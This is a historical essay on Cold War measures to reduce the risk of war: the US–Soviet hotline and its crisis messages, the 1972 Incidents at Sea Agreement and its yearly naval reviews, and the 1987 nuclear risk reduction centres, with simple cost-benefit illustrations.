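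The exchange grew more hostile as Israeli troops advanced into Syria. Kosygin complained repeatedly that events did not match what Johnson was telling him. On the morning of 10 June he warned that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would act in ways that "may bring us into a clash". Robert McNamara, Johnson's defense secretary, recalled the message as a threat of war. Johnson decided he had to look firm and ordered the Sixth Fleet closer to the Syrian coast. He also replied to Kosygin, who answered about an hour after the warning that Johnson's information about an Israeli halt in Syria was "not borne out".

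The crisis then passed, partly because Israel had finished capturing the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline intensified the crisis at this critical moment. Kosygin could have made the same threat through his ambassador, but the hotline carried it to Johnson within minutes, while the fighting continued. Johnson also learned exactly what worried Moscow and had a strong reason to press Israel to stop, so the message may have both raised the danger for an hour and shortened the war.

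In December 1971 the Americans wrote first. India, which had Soviet backing, was defeating Pakistan, and Nixon wanted Moscow to restrain India. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, wrote in his memoirs that he and his deputy, Alexander Haig, drafted a hotline message "to keep up the pressure". Moscow replied the next day that it was making enquiries in India. India declared a ceasefire on 16 December, after the Pakistani army in the east had surrendered. Historians dispute whether India had intended to attack further in the west, so it is unclear whether the message had any effect.

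On 23 October 1973, during the Arab–Israeli war, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, used the hotline to complain that Israel was breaking a ceasefire the superpowers had just arranged, and Nixon replied over it the same day. The most dangerous message of the war came the next evening, when Brezhnev warned through the Soviet embassy that the Soviet Union might act alone. The United States put its forces on higher alert without first sending a question over the hotline. Brezhnev may have chosen the embassy because he expected Kissinger and the ambassador to discuss the message at once, which a teleprinter did not allow.

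Greiner told DW that leaders never relied on the teletype in an acute crisis and that they used the ordinary telephone in both 1967 and 1973. The declassified messages from the 1967 war contradict his account of that war. He is more convincing when he calls the hotline symbolic, a public sign that both governments had learned something from the Cuban missile crisis.

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline at the end of 1979 to protest the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and later called the message the toughest of his presidency. Brezhnev rejected the protest, and Soviet troops stayed in Afghanistan until 1989. Carter could have protested through other channels. Choosing the hotline showed Brezhnev how seriously he took the invasion, but it also meant using an emergency link for a rebuke when there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

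### Whether the link reduced the risk of war

*Reimagining Risk Reduction* (2025), a study from the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation, lists dedicated links, notifications and site visits among the measures that helped clear up ambiguity, including false warnings of attack. The documented record supports the general point better than the part about false warnings. Johnson's message about the *Liberty* removed a real ambiguity. Moscow also reportedly used the hotline in December 1984 to tell Washington about a missile that it had launched by mistake and that crashed in Finland, but there is little evidence for the call. No well-documented case shows a leader using the line to check a warning of nuclear attack before responding.

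A hotline also cannot help a government that does not know it has something to explain. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and some Soviet officials apparently feared that it concealed a real attack. Historians disagree about how serious the alarm was. Neither side is known to have sent a hotline message about it. Washington did not know how worried those officials were, and if Moscow did expect an attack, it had little reason to ask the supposed attacker about it.

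The larger difficulty is that nobody can compare the Cold War with one in which the hotline did not exist. The two countries avoided nuclear war both before and after they installed the link in 1963. Leaders who are frightened enough to install one are likely to behave more carefully anyway, so the absence of a second Cuban missile crisis is weak evidence that the hotline helped. The spread of hotlines to other rivals is also weak evidence, because governments may want one for prestige or as an easy way to look responsible.

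Miller also doubts that a working link always helps in a crisis. Fast messages can rush leaders who would do better to wait, and clear ones can remove the ambiguity that lets an opponent back down without humiliation. A president who writes directly to a counterpart may also leave most of the government and the military uninformed, or act before intelligence staff have finished assessing the situation.

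The model in the previous section gives a rough idea of how effective the link had to be. It assumed that a clash would cost 10,000 units and the cheap measure 0.5 units a year. A government that puts the yearly chance of a clash at 2% gains from the link if it prevents more than 0.25% of clashes. A sceptic who puts the chance at 0.1% needs it to prevent more than 5%. Both thresholds are net of any clashes the link provokes. If the link prevents 6% of clashes but provokes another 2% by carrying threats at bad moments, the sceptic is better off without it. The historical record is too small to show whether the true figure is 4%, 6% or zero, though it suggests that the net effect was positive in 1967, when most messages were about stopping the war.

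Much of the hotline's potential value lies in helping leaders limit or stop a nuclear war, a use that has never been needed. Schelling and others argued that once such a war had started, leaders would need to communicate to do either. He expected that the two sides would probably enter the war reluctantly or by accident, and would then both want a way out. If, for illustration, the link had a one in ten chance of surviving the first attacks, and then a one in ten chance of ending the war with half the damage still to come, it would reduce the expected loss by 0.5%, which alone would satisfy the worried government but not the sceptic.

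The hotline's chance of surviving a nuclear war may have been even lower than one in ten. Miller cites a Harvard group's 1983 warning that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". Desmond Ball, an Australian specialist in nuclear command, concluded in 1991 that it had not been built to function in a war and lacked the endurance for a long one. The American terminal was in the Pentagon, so an attack meant to disable military command there would have hit the terminal too. Satellites and extra terminals made the link less dependent on any single cable but did not remove this weakness. Strengthening the link would mean building equipment that could outlast attacks on both capitals, which would cost much more than a few teleprinters and a rented line.

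The case that the link was worth installing is therefore stronger than the case that it prevented a war. It cost both governments very little and demonstrably helped clarify at least one dangerously ambiguous situation. The harm that can be traced to it consists of threats that leaders could have sent more slowly by other means.

### The link today

According to Miller (2020), Washington and Moscow have kept the link running through every change in their relations since 1963. They have also added more specialised links, including one in 2013 for cyber incidents and one in 2016 to keep their forces apart in Syria.

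Much less is known about the hotline's use since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Greiner told DW in August 2023 that outsiders could not tell whether either side had used it, because governments do not disclose such messages. He was more worried that regular contact between the two countries' diplomats and armed forces had almost stopped, which he thought made the situation different even from the height of the Cold War. In November 2024 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that a secure line between the two presidents existed but was not in use at the time. Presidents Trump and Putin held several publicly announced telephone calls in 2025, but the condition of the dedicated link cannot be inferred from those calls, and its use in 2025 and 2026 remains undisclosed.

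## The Incidents at Sea Agreement: rules of conduct and a yearly review between navies

A hotline message took minutes to send and about an hour to answer, too slow for two captains whose ships were fifty feet apart. American and Soviet warships repeatedly came that close in the 1960s. Until the middle of the decade, most of these encounters happened near the Soviet coast. The Soviet Union then began sending its growing fleet into the oceans, where it obstructed American carrier groups while they launched aircraft or took on fuel. In a paper in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Conflict and Cooperation* (1996), the naval historian David Winkler describes Soviet crews aiming weapons, firing flares, dazzling American ships with searchlights and manoeuvring dangerously.

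American crews behaved much the same way. Elmo Zumwalt, who commanded a destroyer in the Baltic in 1962 and later headed the US Navy, conceded that "it took two to play the game". His Soviet counterpart, Admiral Sergei Gorshkov, complained that American jets flew low over Soviet cargo ships to intimidate them and that American forces obstructed Soviet vessels on the high seas.

### Two collisions in two days

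On 10 May 1967, in the Sea of Japan, the American destroyer USS *Walker* was "shouldering" a Soviet destroyer away from the aircraft carrier USS *Hornet*, running close alongside and crowding it to make it turn away. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's *Shouldering Incident Reminiscent of Sea of Japan Bumpings* (2016), the Soviet ship came within 100 yards fourteen times in two hours, and twice within fifty feet. Shortly after 11 a.m. the hulls scraped together for about a minute. The next afternoon *Walker* and a second Soviet destroyer hit each other harder, leaving a six-inch hole in the American ship and an eight-inch hole in the Soviet one, both above the waterline. Nobody on either ship appeared to be hurt.

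Each navy thought it had proof that the other had planned the second collision. *Walker*'s captain, Stephan McClaren, noticed that the Soviet ship signalled an accusation within two minutes of the impact, and concluded that the message had been drafted beforehand. *The 1967 Walker–Besslednyi Collision* (Streifer and Sabitov, 2020) quotes Gorshkov's claim in the newspaper *Izvestia* that *Walker* had approached with its fenders already hanging over the side, so its crew must have expected to hit something. Anatoly Sobolev, the captain of the first Soviet destroyer, still blamed *Walker* when he published his recollections in 2005. He also revealed that his ship was the *Veskii*, which American publications had for decades misidentified as the *Besslednyi*.

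Officials in Washington did not know why the collisions had happened. Some thought a Soviet captain with general orders to harass the Americans had misjudged a manoeuvre. Others suspected a deliberate provocation over Vietnam, or revenge for American planes buzzing Soviet ships bound for North Vietnam. An American helicopter had also detected a possible submarine nearby an hour before the first collision, so the Soviet destroyer may have been creating a diversion.

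These explanations called for different responses. Rules and better training would help with a clumsy captain but do little about a deliberate provocation. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, suspected a provocation and suggested letting American captains use their weapons. Gorshkov called this irresponsible and asked readers to imagine warships "shooting at each other when they collide".

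### From an unanswered proposal to a signed text

President Johnson's government proposed talks in 1968, on 16 April according to Winkler and in March according to the Federation of American Scientists. The Soviet government ignored the offer for two and a half years, even though a Soviet aircraft crashed near the carrier USS *Essex* in May 1968. On 10 November 1970, Georgi Korniyenko of the Soviet Foreign Ministry told Boris Klosson, the American chargé d'affaires in Moscow, that the "competent organs" were ready to meet.

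The night before, a Soviet destroyer had crossed ahead of the British carrier *Ark Royal* in the Mediterranean and collided with it, killing two Soviet sailors. Klosson wondered whether the collision had changed Soviet minds. Winkler rejects the idea, arguing that no government bureaucracy reacts so quickly. Korniyenko and Klosson were meeting about an American general whose plane had strayed into Soviet Armenia, and Winkler thinks Moscow simply used the meeting as a convenient time to announce a decision it had made for other reasons.

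The inexperience of Soviet captains was one likely reason for Soviet interest in an agreement. At a reception in Leningrad in October 1971, a senior Soviet officer told the American delegate Robert Congdon that the navy had given its new missile ships to men in their early thirties and worried about their maturity and seamanship. Another concern was the Soviet merchant fleet, which had grown from two million tons at the end of the Second World War to more than thirteen million, and which Western navies could easily harass. The Soviet Navy also ranked low among the country's armed services. An agreement would make it the only service with a direct relationship with its American counterpart, and would present it to other countries as the US Navy's equal.

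The evidence for these motives is indirect, since Congdon was recalling the conversation two decades later and Winkler infers most of the rest. But each motive would have given Moscow a reason to sign without accepting the American account of who was harassing whom.

President Nixon ordered preparations through the National Security Council's *National Security Study Memorandum 119* (1971), which asked officials to examine particularly the military and intelligence factors. Intelligence became the main obstacle when the delegations met in Moscow that October. They agreed on most points, but the Soviet side wanted to fix minimum distances for ships and aircraft to keep from each other.

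A fixed distance would have been easier for a nervous young captain to follow than a general duty to be careful, and American participants later told Winkler that the proposal was probably benign. The US Navy opposed it because it wanted to keep observing Soviet ships at close range, and Washington also feared setting a precedent for the international talks on the law of the sea. Outsiders could visit American ships during hundreds of overseas port calls, while Soviet ships were much less accessible, so the Americans would have lost more from a rule that kept both navies at a distance. Soviet officers wanted close views too. Sobolev recalled that intelligence staff aboard the *Veskii* had needed to get within 200 to 300 metres of a new American escort ship to photograph it.

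A numerical example can show why this dispute did not have to end the talks. It uses the earlier model's loss of 10,000 units and a 2% yearly chance of a clash. Suppose that general rules of conduct would prevent 10% of clashes, at a loss of 0.5 units a year to each side. Fixed distances would prevent 15%, but the Americans would lose intelligence worth 15 units.

| Net yearly gain | General rules | Fixed distances |
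|---|---|---|
| United States | 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 | 30 − 15 = 15 |
| Soviet Union | 20 − 0.5 = 19.5 | 30 − 0.5 = 29.5 |

With these invented figures, each government does better by accepting the other's version than by reaching no agreement. In the actual talks, the Americans did not give way, and the Soviet delegation accepted general rules. The two sides agreed that a committee would reconsider fixed distances.

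Moscow also put off a subject it cared about, how military aircraft behaved towards each other. John Warner, the Navy under secretary who led the American delegation, had no authority to discuss it. Sonnenfeldt (1971), in *NSSM on US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Talks*, passed on Warner's warning that the Soviets would withhold final approval until a second round dealt with aircraft. A week later Kissinger (1971), in *National Security Study Memorandum 140*, asked for a study of American planes flying near Soviet aircraft and ships. He also asked whether the result should be an understanding between the two navies or an agreement between governments.

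The second round took place in Washington in May 1972, and the final text included rules for aircraft. Smith's *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet* says the naval staffs needed only two nine-day sessions because they kept to practical matters and avoided political publicity. Warner, by then Navy secretary, and Gorshkov signed for their governments in Moscow on 25 May, during Nixon's summit with Brezhnev. Few people outside the navies took much notice of the agreement. Kissinger called it "a very trivial example of an agreement" in a White House conversation taped just after the summit and transcribed in the State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*.

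The negotiators left out encounters between submerged submarines at American insistence. The US Navy secretly trailed Soviet missile submarines, and it could hardly have negotiated rules for trailing without admitting the practice and accepting limits on it. These dangerous encounters continued after the Cold War, and in February 1992 the American submarine *Baton Rouge* collided with a Russian submarine in the Barents Sea. Brooks, a former American submarine commander, discusses an article in which the Russian analyst Eugene Miasnikov asked whether the collision meant that the Americans could still trail Russian missile submarines.

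### The rules and the machinery behind them

Most of the conduct rules addressed something one navy had been doing to the other. The table combines the Federation of American Scientists' summary with the provisions collected in the European Leadership Network's *Avoiding and Managing Hazardous Incidents in the Euro Atlantic Area Annex* (2016).

| Practice in the 1960s | Rule from 1972 |
|---|---|
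| Steering into carrier groups | Avoid collisions, do not interfere with formations, and do not hinder ships that are launching aircraft or replenishing |
| Shadowing at very close range | Keep a safe distance, without "embarrassing or endangering" the ship under observation |
| Pointing weapons | No simulated attacks on ships or aircraft |
| Firing flares and using searchlights | Do not launch objects towards the other side's ships or light up their bridges |
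| Flying low over ships | Approach with the greatest caution, with no aerobatics overhead and no dropping of hazardous objects nearby |
| Manoeuvring without warning | Use accepted international signals, including when submarines are exercising nearby |

The rules let both navies keep spying on each other, and they applied regardless of why a ship approached. A captain who saw a gun turret swing towards his ship could photograph it and report a violation without having to show whether the other crew was badly trained or acting on orders from Moscow. The rule on distance was weaker, because captains could honestly disagree about what was safe.

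Three procedures supported the rules. Each side would normally give three to five days' notice of anything that might endanger ships or aircraft, such as a missile firing. The navies would exchange information about incidents through naval attachés, their officers at the two embassies, so a complaint no longer had to begin as a diplomatic protest. The two sides' delegations would also meet every year, alternating between the capitals, to review what had happened.

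The first review, in Washington in May 1973, led to a protocol that extended the agreement to merchant and other non-military ships. Each government promised not to make simulated attacks on the other's civilian vessels. Gorshkov had complained for years about American pilots making such attacks, so the Soviet side got something it wanted within a year of giving way on distances.

Other countries copied the arrangement. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members, including the United States, that signed such agreements with Moscow. Some later agreements also banned firing signal rockets towards the other side's ships and using lasers in ways that could injure crews.

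### One complaint from the Barents Sea to Moscow

In the spring of 1980 the US Navy sent the landing ship USS *Harlan County* to the Barents Sea to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises. Winkler describes the resulting complaint in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. The Americans counted six Soviet violations by ships and aircraft between 11 and 18 April. Navy officials in Washington protested to the Soviet naval attaché, Rear Admiral Sakulkin. Two more incidents followed on 20 and 26 April.

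The yearly review was due to open in Moscow on 12 May. Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan in December, and Pentagon officials had already considered delaying the meeting or moving it to Vienna. After the latest incidents, Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the US Navy, considered postponing it. On 29 April, Vice Admiral S. R. Foley recommended that the Pentagon approve a ninety-day delay if Hayward asked for one.

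M. J. Cifrino, a legal adviser, argued against cancelling the review. The Soviets could say that Washington had broken the agreement, and the two governments might then have to renegotiate it. The review was also the place to seek redress for violations, so it made little sense to cancel it because of them. Cifrino won the argument, and two weeks later the American delegation was in Moscow discussing *Harlan County*.

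The Americans showed their displeasure at the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by declining the lavish entertainment that usually accompanied the talks. Their hosts were offended and kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded the country.

Winkler does not record what the Soviet delegation conceded over *Harlan County*, but John Lehman, President Reagan's Navy secretary, described the usual pattern in 1983. When a form of Soviet harassment began to recur, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". The Soviets had also complained about how American fighters flew up alongside their bombers, and the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman was defending a process that his own service ran, but he was also a hawk in a hawkish administration and had little to gain from praising Soviet conduct.

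### Why the navies kept it to themselves

The *Walker* collisions had become a public quarrel within hours. The State Department summoned the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Ford spoke in Congress and Radio Moscow blamed the Americans. After that, neither navy could easily admit a mistake publicly, but officers at a closed review could do so without embarrassing their governments. Winkler reports that the Soviet delegates, who had never accepted fault in *Izvestia*, were willing to accept it at the reviews when their ships had broken the rules.

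The officers' shared profession helped the yearly reviews. Both sides knew what it took to turn a destroyer at speed, so they could judge an explanation on its merits. Diplomats also attended, and *U.S.-China Maritime Confidence Building* (Griffiths 2010) quotes a State Department adviser who was "utterly amazed" by the frankness of a review after one serious incident.

Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel, who led the American side in 1973, told his delegation not to posture, boast or look for secrets. Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie* recounts that an airline had lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, and that at the start of the meeting Weinel told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, with a straight face, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev praised Weinel's honesty for the rest of the visit.

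The two navies valued the relationship for different reasons. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, said his side saw the agreement as technical. Soviet officers saw it as more political, because it set their navy apart from the other Soviet services. That gave them a reason to protect the agreement when relations between the governments were bad. Valuing the relationship also gave both delegations an interest in describing the reviews as a success, and outsiders have had to rely heavily on what the participants chose to tell them.

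### Strains between 1983 and 1988

After Korean Air Lines flight 007 was shot down in September 1983, Soviet ships tried to obstruct the American and Japanese ships searching for its wreckage west of Sakhalin. Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth called this "a very severe challenge to the agreement". The Americans protested through the agreed procedure. Foley, who by then commanded the Pacific Fleet, summed up the message as "cut it out" and said the Soviets complied. At the 1984 review, Kurth found the Soviets open about their conduct and anxious to restore confidence.

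A dispute unrelated to naval conduct disrupted the 1985 review. In March, a Soviet sentry in East Germany shot dead Major Arthur Nicholson, an American liaison officer, and the Pentagon cut back the hospitality planned for the Soviet naval delegation. The review was a closed meeting between specialists, but it was also an official visit, so governments could use it to show anger about something else. Even so, Lehman said the same year that incidents had become far rarer than they were before the agreement.

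On 12 February 1988 two Soviet ships deliberately bumped the cruiser USS *Yorktown* and the destroyer USS *Caron* off Crimea. The American ships had entered waters that Moscow claimed, asserting a right of "innocent passage", which allows ships to cross another state's coastal waters peacefully. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Issues Protest in Black Sea Encounter*, the Soviet Foreign Ministry summoned the American ambassador the next day to complain.

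INCSEA's rules applied to the high seas, so they did not cover this encounter. It was also deliberate, since both crews were carrying out their governments' policy. The admirals discussed it anyway at their review four months later, and Griffiths credits their recommendations with helping to produce a political settlement. The following year, the two governments agreed on a common interpretation of the law of innocent passage. He regards the episode as a success for the agreement because the commanders could communicate during the encounter and the navies could talk frankly afterwards. He also considers it a strength that INCSEA did not try to settle the dispute over the waters themselves. But a rule against careless manoeuvring will not stop a government from ordering its ships to bump another navy's.

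In June 1989 the two countries' senior military officers extended the approach to other forces by signing the Agreement on the Prevention of Dangerous Military Activities. It covered straying into the other side's territory, using lasers that could harm people or equipment, hampering operations in specially designated areas, and interfering with command networks. *Reducing the Risk of Dangerous Military Activities* notes that this was the first time military officers had headed the negotiations, and expresses hope for a much wider network of such talks.

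### What the incident counts can support

Winkler's 2017 book lists some 250 hostile encounters between 1945 and 1972, and more than 300 reportable incidents from 1972 to 2016, according to Bogart in *Book Review*. That is about nine a year before the agreement and seven a year after it.

The two figures do not measure the same thing. The earlier list includes clashes with Soviet client states, while the later one includes incidents with the Chinese navy. The earlier average also combines the late 1960s, when incidents were frequent, with quieter years. And once the two navies had a procedure for reporting incidents, they probably recorded minor ones that earlier crews would have ignored, which would hide some of the improvement.

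Secrecy distorts naval statistics more generally. Streifer and Sabitov cite a 1989 study that found 1,276 accidents in the world's major navies since 1945, nearly 800 of them involving American ships. Its compilers warned that this did not mean the US Navy had a worse record, because they knew of hundreds of Soviet accidents they could not date or describe.

Winkler says that incidents fell substantially in the agreement's first decade, and Lehman's remarks support him. The decline seems fairly certain, but its size is unclear because neither gives yearly counts based on a fixed definition of an incident.

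### Whether the agreement deserves the credit

Winkler considers INCSEA a pioneering success that regulated how sailors and pilots on both sides behaved and survived the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, the invasion of Afghanistan and the Reagan years. Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, argues that the agreement "merely changed the form of confrontation" and did not ease tension. In Zhang's view, both governments cared more about reducing incidents in ways that suited their other aims. The Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?* summarises Zhang's talk, which drew on American records of the negotiations.

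Zhang's account of the motives fits the evidence on fixed distances, submarines and the Soviet Navy's wish for status. But Zhang and Winkler disagree less than they seem to, because Winkler is mostly judging how ships behaved, and Zhang how hostile the two governments remained. Ships that follow each other without pointing guns are still in a confrontation, but it is much less likely to kill anyone by mistake. If the aim was to prevent unintended war between rivals who expected to remain rivals, changing how their ships confronted each other achieved most of it.

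A more serious objection to Winkler is that incidents might have fallen without the agreement, because détente, the easing of relations in the early 1970s, produced both the agreement and a general wish to avoid trouble. But if détente had been the whole cause, harassment should have returned to its old level once détente ended after 1979. There were bad episodes, including *Harlan County*, but the reviews of 1981, 1982 and 1983 were cordial, and Lehman thought naval relations were improving while almost everything else was getting worse.

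Changes in where the fleets sailed could also have reduced incidents. The end of the Vietnam War removed one source of friction. Later the Soviet Navy concentrated on protecting its missile submarines close to home, which may have left fewer of its ships shadowing American carriers. This shift explains the 1980s better than the years just after the signing. Mary Glantz's study of Soviet military journals, in the same Naval History and Heritage Command collection, finds that interest in a global surface fleet peaked in the 1970s. The navies therefore probably had more chances to collide when incidents first fell. Soviet captains were gaining experience over the same period, so better seamanship may explain some of the improvement.

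Data on incidents per encounter would help separate these causes, but none seem to be public. The best evidence for the agreement's effect therefore comes from particular cases, such as the Soviet retreat off Sakhalin after the American protest in 1983, which neither détente nor a change in deployments explains.

The two sides also had some common ground. *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*, which opposes a similar pact with Beijing, stresses that Washington and Moscow shared an interest in freedom of navigation and access to the world's oceans. That is correct, and both navies already recognised the same international rules for avoiding collisions. This made drafting much easier, though each navy wanted open seas partly to threaten the other.

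### American and Russian practice since the Cold War

The agreement passed to Russia after the Soviet Union broke up, and the two navies kept holding reviews, with some gaps of several years. The reviews continued after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and the US Congress then restricted military cooperation with Moscow. TASS reported one in Moscow in June 2016, and the navies met again in Newport, Rhode Island, in July 2017. The U.S. European Command's *US Navy Statement on INCSEA* said that the delegates discuss encounters such as Russian interceptions of American aircraft.

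Close encounters between the two navies also continued. Nine days after the 2016 meeting, the destroyer USS *Gravely* crossed ahead of a Russian frigate in the Mediterranean. Russian television said the Americans had broken the rule on overtaking, while an American official said the frigate had been closing in on a carrier. In June 2019 the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* had to reverse its engines when a Russian destroyer came within 50 to 100 feet, according to the U.S. 7th Fleet's *Russian Navy Ship Maneuvers Unsafe, Unprofessional* (2019).

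Other disputes concerned territory, which INCSEA had never covered. In November 2020 Russia said it had threatened to ram the destroyer USS *John S. McCain* in waters it claims in the Sea of Japan, according to The Daily Beast's *Russia Says It Threatened to Ram U.S. Warship in Sea of Japan*. Eleven months later a Russian destroyer came within about 65 yards of USS *Chafee* in the same sea. The U.S. Pacific Fleet's *Statement regarding USS Chafee (DDG 90)* (2021) called the Russian account of the encounter false but described the interaction as "safe and professional".

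Russian officials still want fixed distances. Admiral Vladimir Komoyedov, a former commander of the Black Sea Fleet, complained in 2016 that the agreement did not specify how close ships and aircraft could come. In an article for the U.S. Naval Institute, the historian Richard Moss suggests that Washington should reconsider fixed distances, at least for encounters involving aircraft. A clear limit would help an American captain who has seconds to decide whether a jet at deck height means to attack. Radar and satellite navigation now make distances easy to measure, and neither navy needs to come so close to watch the other. The intelligence objection of 1971 is therefore somewhat weaker now, although pilots who ignore the current rule to be cautious may also ignore a fixed distance.

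Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, three months before the agreement's fiftieth anniversary. Winkler noted at the time that nobody was planning a celebration, and argued that the negotiators had designed the agreement for such times. In March 2023 a Russian fighter struck the propeller of an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea, forcing its operators to bring it down in the water. The 1972 text defines aircraft as manned craft, so its rules did not strictly cover the drone. Neither government had publicly withdrawn from the agreement by late 2026, but the navies have disclosed so little about their reviews since the invasion that outsiders cannot tell how regularly the admirals still meet.

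## Nuclear risk reduction centres: routine notices in fixed formats

On 30 September 1971, eight months before they signed INCSEA, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement in Washington to tell each other about certain nuclear accidents and missile launches. A working group attached to the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks prepared the text, which appears in the U.S. State Department's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War*. The agreement let each government guard its own weapons against accidental or unauthorised use as it thought necessary, but the duties to notify were more specific.

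| Event | When to notify | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon | Immediately | It could create a risk of nuclear war |
| Missile-warning systems detect unidentified objects or show signs of interference | Immediately | It could create a risk of nuclear war |
| A planned missile launch | In advance | The missile will leave national territory in the other side's direction |

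Urgent notices were to go mainly over the hotline, and governments could send the rest through any channel, including their embassies. The negotiators did not agree on a format for the notices or choose an office to handle them.

Whether a missile leaves the country in the other side's direction is a question of fact, but a government has to judge whether an accident could start a war, and it has reasons to keep quiet about its own accidents. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five missile launches from the United States. Gottemoeller and Zhukov (2023), in *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, recount that one officer, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert. The 1971 agreement arguably obliged Moscow to report the false alarm. But doing so would have revealed to Washington that Soviet warning satellites were unreliable, less than a month after the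 Korean airliner was shot down. The episode became widely known only in the 1990s.

### From crisis centres to message offices

In 1982 Senators Sam Nunn, Henry Jackson and John Warner proposed an amendment requiring the Pentagon to study ways of making a nuclear confrontation less likely. Warner had led the American delegation to the INCSEA talks. One of the senators' ideas was a "crisis control center". According to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1984), the Pentagon replied in April 1983 that a multilateral centre in a neutral country was infeasible and a US–Soviet one premature.

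The Pentagon feared that Soviet staff would use a centre to spy or to spread false information. It also thought a centre might become a "cumbersome, extra layer" in decisions when speed mattered most. It did not want to give Moscow an automatic say in every crisis, including those that Soviet involvement would make worse. It proposed four other measures: facsimile machines for the hotline, a link between the two military commands, faster links to the embassies, and an international agreement to consult about nuclear terrorism. Moscow was willing to upgrade the hotline but showed little interest in the military and embassy links.

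Nunn and Warner had meanwhile assembled a working group of former officials and senior officers. At a Stanford meeting in early 1983, one member, the former Pentagon research chief William Perry, had endorsed a joint US–Soviet centre, according to *Next Steps in the Creation of an Accidental Nuclear War Prevention Center*. In November the group recommended centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed day and night. Each would receive liaison officers from the other country, as a first step towards jointly staffed centres.

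The senators put the proposal into a resolution in February 1984. The State Department wanted to explore the Pentagon's four measures first, but the committee approved the resolution without objection. The table compares what the two governments agreed in 1987 with the working group's aim of joint staffing and the resolution's five functions.

| Proposed in 1983–84 | Agreed in 1987 |
|---|---|
| Joint staffing, beginning with liaison officers | Each government staffs its own centre |
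| Discuss procedures for a third party's use of nuclear weapons | Left out |
| Keep in close contact during a nuclear threat by a third party | Left out |
| Share information about groups that might acquire nuclear weapons | Possible only as a voluntary message |
| Explain military activities that might be misunderstood in a crisis | Kept for certain missile launches |
| Hold a dialogue on nuclear doctrines and forces | Left out |

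By 1986 leading advocates had stopped asking for a joint staff. *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Blechman and Krepon, 1986) recommended separate national centres, which officers from the other side's embassy might visit under escort. It proposed that the centres begin as clearinghouses for information, and called it unwise to use them to settle disputes. In a crisis, leaders would still rely mainly on diplomats and the hotline.

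A joint staff would have had to evaluate events together, for example by deciding whether a radar trace was a missile or a fault. Its Soviet and American members might have disagreed, or suspected each other of lying. Separate offices avoid this problem because they only exchange reports, and each government decides for itself what to make of the reports it receives. Washington and Moscow returned to the idea of joint staffing with the early-warning centre they agreed on between 1998 and 2000.

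Some American commentators blamed the Reagan administration for the narrow result, suspecting that it wanted to limit Congress's influence on the negotiations. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports suggesting that the Soviet side was responsible. The American delegation suggested several roles, including notices of military exercises, but the Soviet delegation insisted on keeping the centres strictly nuclear. Both accounts may be partly right, since the Pentagon had opposed the broader version before anyone asked Moscow about it.

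The two governments also feared different things. Americans feared that one side would misread the other or that a third party would draw both into a war, while Soviet leaders worried most about a direct conflict with an increasingly powerful United States. Three of the five functions in the Senate resolution concerned third parties or terrorists and so did little about the main Soviet fear, but a notice of a missile launch was useful whichever of these dangers a government had in mind.

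Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, agreed at their Geneva summit in November 1985 to have experts study the idea. The experts met twice in 1986, and formal negotiations took only a few days in January and May 1987. According to a White House statement in the Reagan Library (1987), Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense, co-led the American team. Perle was among the administration's best-known sceptics of arms control, so his part in the agreement suggests that the final version had resolved the Pentagon's main objections.

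The U.S. State Department's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* gives the text that Secretary of State George Shultz and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze signed on 15 September. In the preamble, both governments named misinterpretation, miscalculation and accident as possible causes of nuclear war, which they had not done in the 1963 hotline memorandum. They did not discuss which of them was more likely to miscalculate or how likely a war was.

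### How a notice travels

The centres opened on 1 April 1988, the American one in the State Department and the Soviet one in the Ministry of Defence. They used the same type of equipment as the upgraded hotline but communicated over a separate satellite link.

To send a notice, American staff fill in a format that both governments have already approved. In the original system, an operator first contacted the Moscow centre over the "orderwire", a typed service line that the two operators used to arrange the transmission and deal with any problems, and then sent the encrypted notice. As on the hotline, each side wrote in its own language, and staff at the receiving end translated the text and passed it to the officials who needed it. A printer copied everything on the orderwire, so each side had a record of what its operators had sent and acknowledged. An acknowledgement confirms only that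 the message has arrived, not that the recipient accepts its contents.

Fixed formats save time for both sender and recipient. Translators know where to find the date and the coordinates, and officials do not need to search the wording for hidden meanings. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices as in effect "preauthorized", because nobody has to ask a minister before sending one. President Johnson's staff, by contrast, had to draft their 1967 message about the USS *Liberty* from scratch.

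The hotline remained reserved for heads of government. According to the U.S. State Department, the centres did not replace the hotline or ordinary diplomacy, and the two governments did not intend them to manage crises. Either side may also send a message that no agreement requires, "as a display of good will". Representatives of the two centres meet at least once a year to discuss how the system is working. By 2023 the operators were testing the line every two hours, with a person at each end.

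### A missile launch notice, field by field

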